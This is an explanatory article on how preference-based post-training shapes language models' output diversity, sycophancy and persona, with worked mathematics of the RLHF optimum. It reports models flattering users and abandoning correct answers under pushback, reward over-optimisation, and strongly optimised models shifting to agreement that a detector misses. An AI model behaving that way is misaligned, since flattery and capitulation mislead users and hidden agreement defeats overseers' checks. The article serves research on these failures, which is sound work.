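# How preference-based post-training affects a language model's consistency, sycophancy and persona

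## How preference-based training works and what it is said to change

Preference-based post-training adjusts a language model using judgments that one answer is better than another. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it accounts for much of the difference between a program that continues a passage and an assistant such as ChatGPT. OpenAI established the standard method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model. Researchers have since blamed this training for less varied answers and a tendency to agree with users. They disagree about whether it makes a model's character more or less coherent.

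### One prompt through the stages

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida, and continued with dated news items and a note on the calendar for 2009, the kind of text that surrounds such sentences on the web. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

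Most of the change in format comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers still train the model to predict the next token, but on example prompts paired with answers to imitate. If a prompt asks who was US president in 2006, the example answer might be "George W. Bush was president in 2006", and training raises the probability of each token in that answer in turn. The model learns the question-and-answer format and, with it, a first version of the assistant persona.

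Preference optimisation works on whole answers. Suppose the fine-tuned model produces two correct replies, a bare "Bush" and a full sentence with the dates of office. If a judge prefers the full sentence, training makes replies of that kind more likely and bare ones less likely. SFT has no step that makes rejected replies less likely, because its examples only show the model what to imitate.

Many recent training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the model's answer with a stored reference or runs a set of tests on it, and the result becomes the reward. Here a checker would give 1 for Bush and 0 for Clinton, whatever the tone of the reply.

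Real pipelines don't separate these stages so cleanly. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an Instruct model that went through SFT on about 2.15 million prompts, preference optimisation on about 260,000 and reinforcement learning on about 172,000. Its base model had already seen instruction data and written-out reasoning late in pretraining, so it is not purely a predictor of found text. The RLVR stage also includes rewards that are not verifiable. About 50,000 of its prompts are general chat, for which another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, grades the reply between 0 and 1, in many cases without a reference answer. If a model grows more agreeable at that stage, the reason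 may be that the grading model gives agreeable replies higher scores.

### From a judgment to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a second model to turn people's comparisons of answers into numerical scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, to give the better-ranked answer in each pair the higher score. The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that a rater would prefer the first answer. A difference of zero predicts an even split, and a difference of one predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose the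 higher-scoring answer.

The language model then writes an answer, the reward model scores it without a rater having to read it, and the training algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the reward model only estimates what raters like, developers subtract a KL penalty from its score, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those it had after SFT. The penalty's weight, β, controls how much movement they allow.

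The penalty limits a known failure but does not eliminate it. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the reward score a proxy objective. With enough training against a proxy, the score keeps rising while the quality people wanted begins to fall. This is called over-optimisation. Lambert counts sycophancy among the ways current RLHF techniques can make a model serve its users' needs less well.

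Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair, their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO and RLHF have the same objective in theory, but RLHF scores answers that the model has just written, while DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues also state that the KL constraint preserves variety and keeps a model from settling on single high-reward answers, but later analyses contest this.

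### Whose preferences

About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test labelled the data used to train InstructGPT, and they agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe the training target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and OpenAI's researchers.

Many open models are trained on preference data that does not come from a group of human raters. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) break down the preference data of Olmo 3 Instruct in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. In 125,000 pairs, one answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the other from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. The larger model's answer is automatically labelled as better, without anyone comparing the two. In another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool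 of 23 open models. The last 10,000 are synthetic conversations of several turns. The automatic pairs are based on what Ettinger and colleagues call delta learning, the idea that the contrast between two answers matters more for training than the absolute quality of either. About half of this data therefore trains the model to answer more like a large Qwen model and less like a small one.

Results from such models may not apply to RLHF on human ratings, because people can bring a liking for flattery into the data. A rule based on model size cannot introduce that preference, but it can introduce any trait that the large model has and the small one lacks. Blank and colleagues found one such trait, which is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which every model first answered correctly, and then objected with lines such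 as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Qwen3 32B switched to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In Tülu 3, whose pairs came entirely from a GPT judge and a different pool of models, the rate fell slightly after DPO, so knowing that a developer used DPO is evidently not enough to predict the outcome.

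Commercial developers draw on both human and AI judgment. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. *Claude's new constitution*, the company's announcement of the document setting out the values it wants in its models, describes Claude constructing training data. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier account from Anthropic in which Claude ranks its own answers by how well they fit a list of character traits, and Anthropic then trains a preference model on the rankings.

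### The effects and how researchers test for them

Writers on the subject use "sycophancy", "consistency" and "collapse" for several different things. The table fixes one sense for each.

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity collapse | A large loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt | Sixteen requests for a short story bring sixteen stories about a lighthouse keeper |
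| Deference | A shift towards a claim that the prompt already contains | A user writes "I think Australia's capital is Sydney. What is it?" and the model answers Sydney |
| Capitulation | Dropping an answer already given because the user objects | The model answers Canberra, the user says "That's wrong", and the model switches to Sydney |
| Social sycophancy | Protecting the user's self-image by validating, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful framing | A user admits to reading a partner's messages and the model praises the user's concern for honesty |
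| Consistency across samples | Agreement among repeated answers to one prompt | Five requests for the president in 2006 bring Bush five times |
| Consistency across wordings | Agreement when the phrasing or format changes | The model backs a policy in a yes-or-no question and again in a request for advice |
| Consistency between statement and action | A match between what a model reports about itself and what it does | A model that describes itself as cautious picks the safer bet in a gambling task |
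| Consistency over a conversation | A position that holds from turn to turn unless new evidence arrives | The view in turn 2 is still the view in turn 40 |
| Persona stability | A voice, values and self-description that persist across contexts | After an hour of playing a pirate, the model returns to its usual manner when the game ends |

Different forms of sycophancy need different tests, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses one for each of three forms. For deference to opinions, the prompt gives a short biography that includes the user's beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A neutral model would agree with the user half the time. For capitulation, the model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces four rebuttals, ranging from simple disagreement to an argument with a citation. For social sycophancy, a judge model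 grades replies to requests for advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) treats deference and capitulation separately because a model may score high on one and low on the other. It cites work in which base models seldom gave up a correct answer when challenged without an argument, while post-trained models did. Yang and colleagues, whose rebuttals include arguments and citations, found high rates of capitulation in base models as well. Some of the disagreement may come from how capitulation is measured. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a count of changed answers reflects both how strongly a claim pulls a model and how firmly the model held its original answer. The same pull that overturns an answer held with 51% confidence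 will leave one held with 99% confidence unchanged. The paper finds that post-training changes this firmness far more than it changes the pull.

### Where the notions overlap

If a model gives the same answer every time, that counts as a collapse in diversity on one measure and as consistency on another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) sampled sixteen answers per prompt from thirteen Olmo 3 checkpoints and estimated how many distinct meanings they contained. On grade-school mathematics problems, the estimate for the finished models was about 1.3. This loss of variety is mostly good for people who want correct answers, because some of the lost answers were mistakes. The base model got 56% of these problems right on a single attempt, while Olmo 3 Think, which reasons step by step before it answers, got 93%. Greater accuracy would not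 justify a similar loss of variety in short stories.

Variety that remains after training is just as hard to interpret. Olmo 3 Think's answers to questions about contested values converged in overall meaning, but an automatic classifier still found contradictions between them. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether these contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

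A sycophantic model can be consistent in one respect and inconsistent in another. If it agrees with a socialist about taxes in one chat and with a libertarian in the next, it contradicts itself but agrees with the user every time. Yang and colleagues' test of social sycophancy includes 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same dispute from both sides. A model that clears both writers of blame behaves predictably but gives inconsistent verdicts. A stubborn model can also seem consistent, because it keeps its answer even when the user has corrected a real error. For this reason, Yang and colleagues count a changed answer as capitulation only when it goes from right to wrong. A claim that training makes a model "more consistent" is therefore clear only if it specifies whether the answer, the stated value, the conduct or the manner stays the same.

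### Rival accounts of what the training does

One hypothesis is that preference-based training makes a model less coherent. A preference judgment compares two answers to one prompt, without checking either against what the model told another user or what it does when carrying out a task. If judges tend to favour whichever reply pleases in the moment, training should produce a model that changes its positions to suit the audience and describes itself in ways that don't match its behaviour. Under this hypothesis, post-trained models should contradict themselves more than their base models do when the wording or the user changes.

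The opposing hypothesis is that the same training builds a stable character. A base model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice, and hundreds of thousands of judgments in favour of one manner should narrow that range to something like a single speaker. Some developers pursue this deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which has a central role in training, describes the character the company wants its model to have, though it notes that the model's behaviour may fall short. If this hypothesis is right, a model's self-descriptions should be more consistent with one another after post-training and should persist through long conversations. The two hypotheses could both be partly true, since a model could have a steady voice but easily swayed opinions.

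Other training stages may cause most of these changes. Yang and colleagues followed three open model families through training and found that the SFT checkpoints already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy score that the same models had after preference optimisation. The jump in capitulation that Blank and colleagues measured at the DPO stage suggests a larger role for preference optimisation. How much variety a model loses at each stage depends on the training data. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and only 4 points more at DPO, while Olmo 3 Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23 points at DPO.

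Comparisons between training stages don't separate the effects of the data from those of the method. Lambert makes this point about early chat models that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. He thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method, because the developers' data guidelines helped set the balance between safety and helpfulness. Much SFT data also now comes from models such as GPT-4.1 that have themselves been through preference training. A new model may therefore learn earlier raters' preferences by imitation before it sees any preference pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot trace that influence.

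## The mathematics of narrower outputs and greater agreement

One can separate the effect of the preference data from that of the training method by holding the judgments fixed and deriving the model that perfect training would produce. For RLHF, the result is a short formula that combines the starting model's probabilities, the reward and the KL weight β. The formula implies both less varied outputs and greater agreement, each under its own conditions.

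### The optimum of the training objective

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the score of answer y. The probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is then

P(y over y′) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))]

If 60 raters in 100 prefer y, the two scores differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

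Now write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the same probability in the model under training. The objective of RLHF is to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The starting model, which some papers call the base model, is usually the SFT checkpoint, so the results describe only the preference stage.

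GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, analyse the best possible solution to this problem. To find it, combine the two sums into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The values of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

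π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The whole objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π⋆. Training cannot change β log Z, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π⋆. This optimum gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO has the same optimum in theory.

A very large β leaves the model almost unchanged, since exp(r/β) is then close to 1 for every answer. A small β makes the weights differ sharply between answers with different rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that with no penalty and a single top-scoring answer, the optimal model gives that answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Technically, any positive β prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*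 (2025) includes a proof that every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is weak because that probability can be one in a million.

### From a 60–40 preference to 98–2

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to a population of raters who disagree. Suppose there are two possible answers and a share p of the raters prefers y. Under Bradley–Terry, exp(r(y)) is proportional to p and exp(r(y′)) to 1 − p. Putting this into the optimum gives

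π⋆(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β)

Training thus raises the raters' preference odds to the power 1/β. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the first answer's share of the two rises from 50% to about 98%.

| β | Share of an answer that 60% prefer | Share of an answer that 80% prefer |
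|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the bottom row is at the mild end of normal practice. These figures assume the reward is in Bradley–Terry units. A developer who rescales the reward before training changes the effective β by the same factor.

The result extends to longer lists of answers if one set of scores can describe all the raters' choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the starting model gives the four answers equally often, training with β = 0.1 raises the probability of the minimum-wage answer to more than 99.99%, leaving less than 0.01% for the answers chosen by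 the other 45%.

The same arithmetic can make a model worse at hard problems. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. If the starting model uses both methods equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal model would try coordinates about once in 59 attempts.

Whether this sharpening does harm depends on why the raters disagreed. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues trained on, raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, and much of this may be random error. If one answer is better and the 40% were careless, a model that gives the better answer 98% of the time has corrected their mistakes, as a majority vote would. If the 40% hold a different political view or like another style, the same model has erased a real difference in what people prefer. The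 Bradley–Terry model treats both cases alike because it only uses the proportion of raters who preferred each answer.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, while Rafailov and colleagues claim that it preserves variety. These claims are mostly compatible because the penalty has two parts. Subtracting the KL divergence adds one bonus for entropy, meaning spread among the answers, and another for answers that were already likely under the starting model. A single number, β, sets the weight of both. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 would restore the 60–40 split, but it would also make the pull toward the starting model's behavior, good and bad, ten times as strong. Slocum and colleagues therefore propose separate weights. Removing the penalty would eliminate variety entirely, but their complaint is that developers set it too low to protect variety and cannot raise it without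 losing much of the benefit of training.

### When the optimum has one peak and when it has several

The 60–40 example assumed equal starting probabilities, which is rarely true of real answers. GX-Chen and colleagues treat the general case with a ratio in which Z cancels:

log[π⋆(y₁)/π⋆(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If two answers are equally likely before training, only the gap between their rewards determines which becomes more likely, and a small β magnifies the effect of that gap. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If both answers are excellent stories, the trained model will in effect never produce the lower-scoring one.

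When two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and the answers keep their starting ratio, whatever β is. This is normally the case for correct answers in RLVR. If the starting model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, the optimal model does too. Lowering β removes wrong answers but doesn't change the ratio between the two methods. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, since they want all high-reward answers to have high probability. It is milder than the failure in the 60–40 example, because the objective preserves an existing imbalance without increasing it.

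When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, the two answers end up equally likely only if

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the starting model produced the first about 6.7 times as often as the second. According to the equation, the two should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. In the simulation, the more familiar output led at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10, as predicted. The optimum has two sizeable peaks when β is near 0.132. At β = 0.10, the equation makes the better output less than twice as likely as the familiar one, but at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

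Some researchers had hoped to avoid collapse by reversing the direction of the KL penalty, so that it measures the starting model's divergence from the trained one. This changes the formula for the optimum, but GX-Chen and colleagues found that the optimum still concentrates on a single region under common settings. Their title overstates their result, because the optimum can have several peaks if the rewards of good answers are nearly equal and the starting model already gives each of them a reasonable probability. It tends to have one peak when β is small and the reward model distinguishes finely between answers.

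### Agreement as a covariance

The formula for π⋆ applies to any trait of an answer, including agreement with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to derive when training makes a model more likely to endorse a false claim. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". Let A(y) be 1 if an answer endorses the claim and 0 if it doesn't. They measure sycophancy as the average of A over prompts that contain a false claim. This measure covers deference, as well as capitulation when the claim is a user's objection to a correct earlier answer, but it leaves out flattery that involves no false claim.

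Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a large β in their paper means strong optimisation. Here β remains the penalty weight.

Write w(y) for the factor exp(r(y)/β) and E for an average over the starting model's answers. The trained model's rate of agreement is E[A·w]/E[w], because π⋆ reweights each answer by w. Subtracting the starting rate E[A] gives

change in agreement = (E[A·w] − E[A]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(A, w) / E[w]

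Under their first theorem, agreement rises if, among the answers the starting model already gives, agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than correcting ones, and it falls if they tend to have smaller weights. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, likewise interprets the theorem to mean that the outcome depends on bias in the comparison data and that RLHF does not amplify sycophancy uniformly.

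Since A is either 0 or 1, the theorem reduces to a rule about odds. Let m₁ be the average weight of the agreeing answers and m₀ that of the correcting ones. Then

odds of agreement after training = odds before × m₁/m₀

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 3 to 7, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. That score difference corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 62% of the time. With β = 0.5, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72. The odds of agreement become about 1.16 to 1, and the rate of agreement rises to about 54%. If correcting answers score 0.5 more instead, the same training lowers the rate to about 14%.

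| Agreement before | Reward gap in favour of agreement | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | 54% | 98% |
| 30% | −0.5 | 14% | 0.3% |
| 1% | +0.5 | 2.7% | 60% |
| 1% | −0.5 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The rate of agreement changes by a(1 − a)(m₁ − m₀)/E[w], where a is the starting rate. The product a(1 − a) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at either end, so a model that almost never agrees at first has little agreement to amplify. With β = 0.5, a starting rate of 1% rises only to about 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident starting model effectively eliminates the effect, but this holds for moderate optimisation and not for strong optimisation. With β = 0.1, still within the usual range, the same bias raises the 1% rate to 60% (last column of the table).

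If β is large enough that training changes the model only slightly, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in agreement is approximately a(1 − a) times the mean reward gap, divided by β. The mean reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. In the 30% example, the approximation gives 51%, compared with the exact figure of 54%. By their second theorem, a positive mean gap is enough for agreement to rise under weak optimisation. Across a set of prompts, each gap is weighted by a(1 − a), so prompts on which the model initially agrees about half the time count most.

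Average reward scores alone are not enough to predict the effect of strong optimisation, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all agreeing answers score 1, most corrections score 0 and a few corrections score much higher. If one correction in ten scores 3, the mean gap favours agreement by 0.7, and with β = 2 a starting agreement rate of 30% rises to about 34%. Under stronger optimisation, with β = 0.5, it falls to about 7%, because the optimal model mostly gives the rare, high-scoring correction. Rare flattering answers with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

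### From biased raters to a biased reward

The covariance theorem takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues then ask why a reward model would favour agreement. They consider only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. They measure rater bias as the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for a pair equal the agreeing answer's reward score minus the correcting answer's, so rater bias equals the mean reward gap. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the reward model reproduces the raters' bias in full.

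Because the measure averages log odds, it can favour the opposite side from a count of wins. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 5% are so absurd that they lose 9,999 times in 10,000. Agreement wins 57% of all comparisons, but the average log odds are about −0.08, so the mean gap slightly favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when raters prefer agreement almost every time. Severe penalties for the worst flattery can offset a mild, widespread preference for agreement, at least under weak optimisation.

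Real preferences don't always fit a single scale of scores, since people may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Another theorem allows for this misfit. Let ε be the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then the mean reward gap is at least the rater bias minus ε/[δ(1 − δ)]. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 3 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.33, so a rater bias of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.17. With an error of 5 points, the subtracted term exceeds 0.5, and the theorem no longer guarantees a positive gap. The paper gives an example with four answers in which the fitted reward favours correction even though the raters' bias favours agreement.

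Rater bias in this sense is a preference for whichever side the user has taken, rather than for one fixed side of a debate. It can therefore be positive for two prompts that express opposite views on the same question. Balancing a dataset between left-wing and right-wing users would not remove it, and the optimal model would tend to support both. The hypothesis of growing incoherence requires this mechanism, which operates only where the bias is positive.

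Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have such a bias. Raters may favour replies that seem supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the misconception and take agreement for accuracy. If the second reason is important, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. The paper does not test this conjecture.

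The mathematics also applies when an AI model makes the comparisons, because the theorems use only how often one answer wins. In RLVR, where a program checks the answers, a correct checker would always give false agreement the lower score. Shapira and colleagues would therefore treat a reward gap in favour of agreement as a fault in the checker.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the starting model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. Then

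change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

An answer is returned only if it beats N − 1 others, which happens with probability U^(N−1). A larger N puts more weight on answers at the very top of the ranking.

Suppose the model that agrees 30% of the time scores every agreeing answer above every correction. With N = 2, the covariance is 0.105 and the rate of agreement rises by 21 percentage points to 51%. A direct count confirms this, because a correction wins only if both answers are corrections, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With N = 4, the rate is 76%. If every correction outscores every agreeing answer instead, the rate with N = 4 falls below 1%.

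These figures would be the same whether the reward gap were 0.01 or 10, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. In KL-penalised training, a tiny gap has a tiny effect unless β is also tiny. The best-of-N theorem is also exact for the procedure developers run, whereas π⋆ describes a training run that reaches its optimum. These properties make best-of-N a convenient way to test whether a particular reward model favours agreement.

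### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues use the same mathematics to design a correction. They look for a model that agrees with false claims no more often than the starting model did, and that otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary optimum π⋆. If π⋆ already meets the condition, nothing needs to change. If it doesn't, the standard method is to attach a price η to agreement and minimise

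KL(π, π⋆) + η · (average of A under π)

This has the same form as the original objective, with π⋆ in place of the starting model and −ηA in place of the reward, so its solution is π⋆(y) exp(−ηA(y)), rescaled to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the weight of each agreeing answer is multiplied by exp(−η), and the weights of the corrections stay the same. Setting η = λ/β gives the solution of ordinary RLHF with the modified reward r(y) − λA(y).

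The odds rule then gives λ:

odds after = odds before × (m₁/m₀) × exp(−λ/β)

The odds return to their starting value when exp(λ/β) equals m₁/m₀, which means

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, λ is zero. In the example with a gap of +0.5 and β = 0.5, m₁/m₀ is exp(1), so λ is 0.5. This penalty cancels the gap exactly, so the odds return to 3 to 7 and the agreement rate returns to 30%. With a gap of −0.5 there is no penalty, so the agreement rate stays at its improved level of 14%.

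When scores vary within each group, the required penalty λ generally differs from the mean gap. In the case with one excellent correction in ten and β = 2, the mean gap is 0.7 but λ is only about 0.4. Subtracting 0.7 would reduce agreement below its starting rate and produce a larger KL divergence than subtracting 0.4.

The penalty doesn't affect the relative probabilities of two corrections, or of two agreeing answers, so it preserves whatever else the model learned from the reward within each group. It also preserves any sycophancy the model had at the start, so a model that learned during SFT to agree 30% of the time will still do so. Shapira and colleagues regard a separate λ for each prompt as too resource-intensive and unlikely to generalise, and propose a single λ for all prompts with false claims. This holds the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement may rise on some prompts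 and fall on others.

The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to identify false claims, since a penalty on all agreement would teach a model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real detectors are noisy, because users often imply a view without stating it and a neutral reply can shade into soft endorsement. Even modest error can undo the correction. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in five. In the running example, the corrected model then agrees about 36% of the time, and undetected endorsements grow from a fifth of all agreement to two-fifths. If β is 0.1, the penalty is still 0.5, but the undetected answers keep their full weight of exp(5), and the rate of agreement reaches 93%. Strong optimisation would therefore replace open agreement with agreement that the detector misses. The paper's analysis of the penalty is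 theoretical, so it doesn't measure how large such errors would be in practice.

### What changes when training falls short of the ideal

The formula for π⋆ assumes that training finds the best distribution for every prompt. An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that real runs can end in a narrower one. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between the two numbers. In ordinary training across several values of β, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model had favoured. A strong initial preference could explain the collapses to 1, but the optimum does not predict a collapse to 2.

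Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause of narrower outputs in how probabilities change during training. They study a simplified learner with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the current average reward. The log ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the first answer's probability times its advantage, minus the same product for the second. In an example where correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, one correct answer has a probability of 50%, another correct answer 30% and a wrong one 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The products are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer's lead grows even though the two are equally good.

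Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty only opposes it. In their equation, however, the advantage of correct answers approaches zero as wrong ones disappear, which weakens the pull and may slow the collapse. With a penalty, there is also a single optimum, which keeps the starting ratio between equally good answers. The drift therefore matters most in runs too short for a small β to take effect. Ordinary runs may well be this short, and the experiment with 1 and 2 fits this account better than it fits the optimum alone.

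A neural network may also be unable to represent π⋆. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot produce the full variety of valid answers without also producing some invalid ones. Training is then limited to the distributions that the network can represent. It weights validity by 1/β, while the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model has a fixed weight. Suppose a varied model is valid 99% of the time, and a narrow one always repeats a single valid answer that the starting model gave once in a thousand attempts. The narrow model's KL penalty is log 1,000, or about 6.9. At β = 0.001, its extra percentage point of validity adds 10 to its score, so it scores higher than the varied model. At β = 0.1, the same gain adds only 0.1, which is too little to offset the penalty. The paper's qualitative prediction is that a small β can cause collapse even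 where π⋆ would have preserved variety among correct answers.

Unlimited data is an equally strong assumption. Suppose a population is split 60–40 between two answers, but only ten raters judge the pair. About one time in six, the less popular answer will get at least six of the ten votes. A reward fitted to that pair alone would then score the less popular answer higher. If the model initially gave both answers equal probability, the optimum with β = 0.1 would give the less popular one at least 98%. Reward models pool information from many prompts, which reduces such errors but introduces others where prompts look alike and people's preferences differ. Shapira and colleagues note that limited models and over-optimisation of the reward could change the amplification they predict.

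Pooling also weakens the claim that only mixed pairs matter. In the theory, each prompt has its own distribution, and a comparison on one prompt does not affect the distribution for another. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, and Blank and colleagues found that capitulation can pass from one model to another through preference pairs with neutral content. Removing every pair that sets agreement against correction would therefore not guarantee an unbiased result.

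The theorems do not establish how often the conditions for amplification hold. When Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score responses to prompts containing users' mistakes, agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so the gap favoured correction on most of them. The small changes that Yang and colleagues measured at the preference stage are compatible with unbiased preference data. But under the odds rule, a sizeable bias in the judgments can also produce a small increase if the model already agrees often. For example, with a gap of +0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that agrees 90% of the time before preference optimisation rises only to 96%.

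## What raters, reward models and users reward

The mathematics predicts growing sycophancy only if the judgments behind the reward favour agreement over correction. The claim that they do goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly at Anthropic, first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and they sometimes changed correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the team looked there for the cause.

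### The weight of agreement in human ratings

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that the rater chose an answer, with the other features held equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

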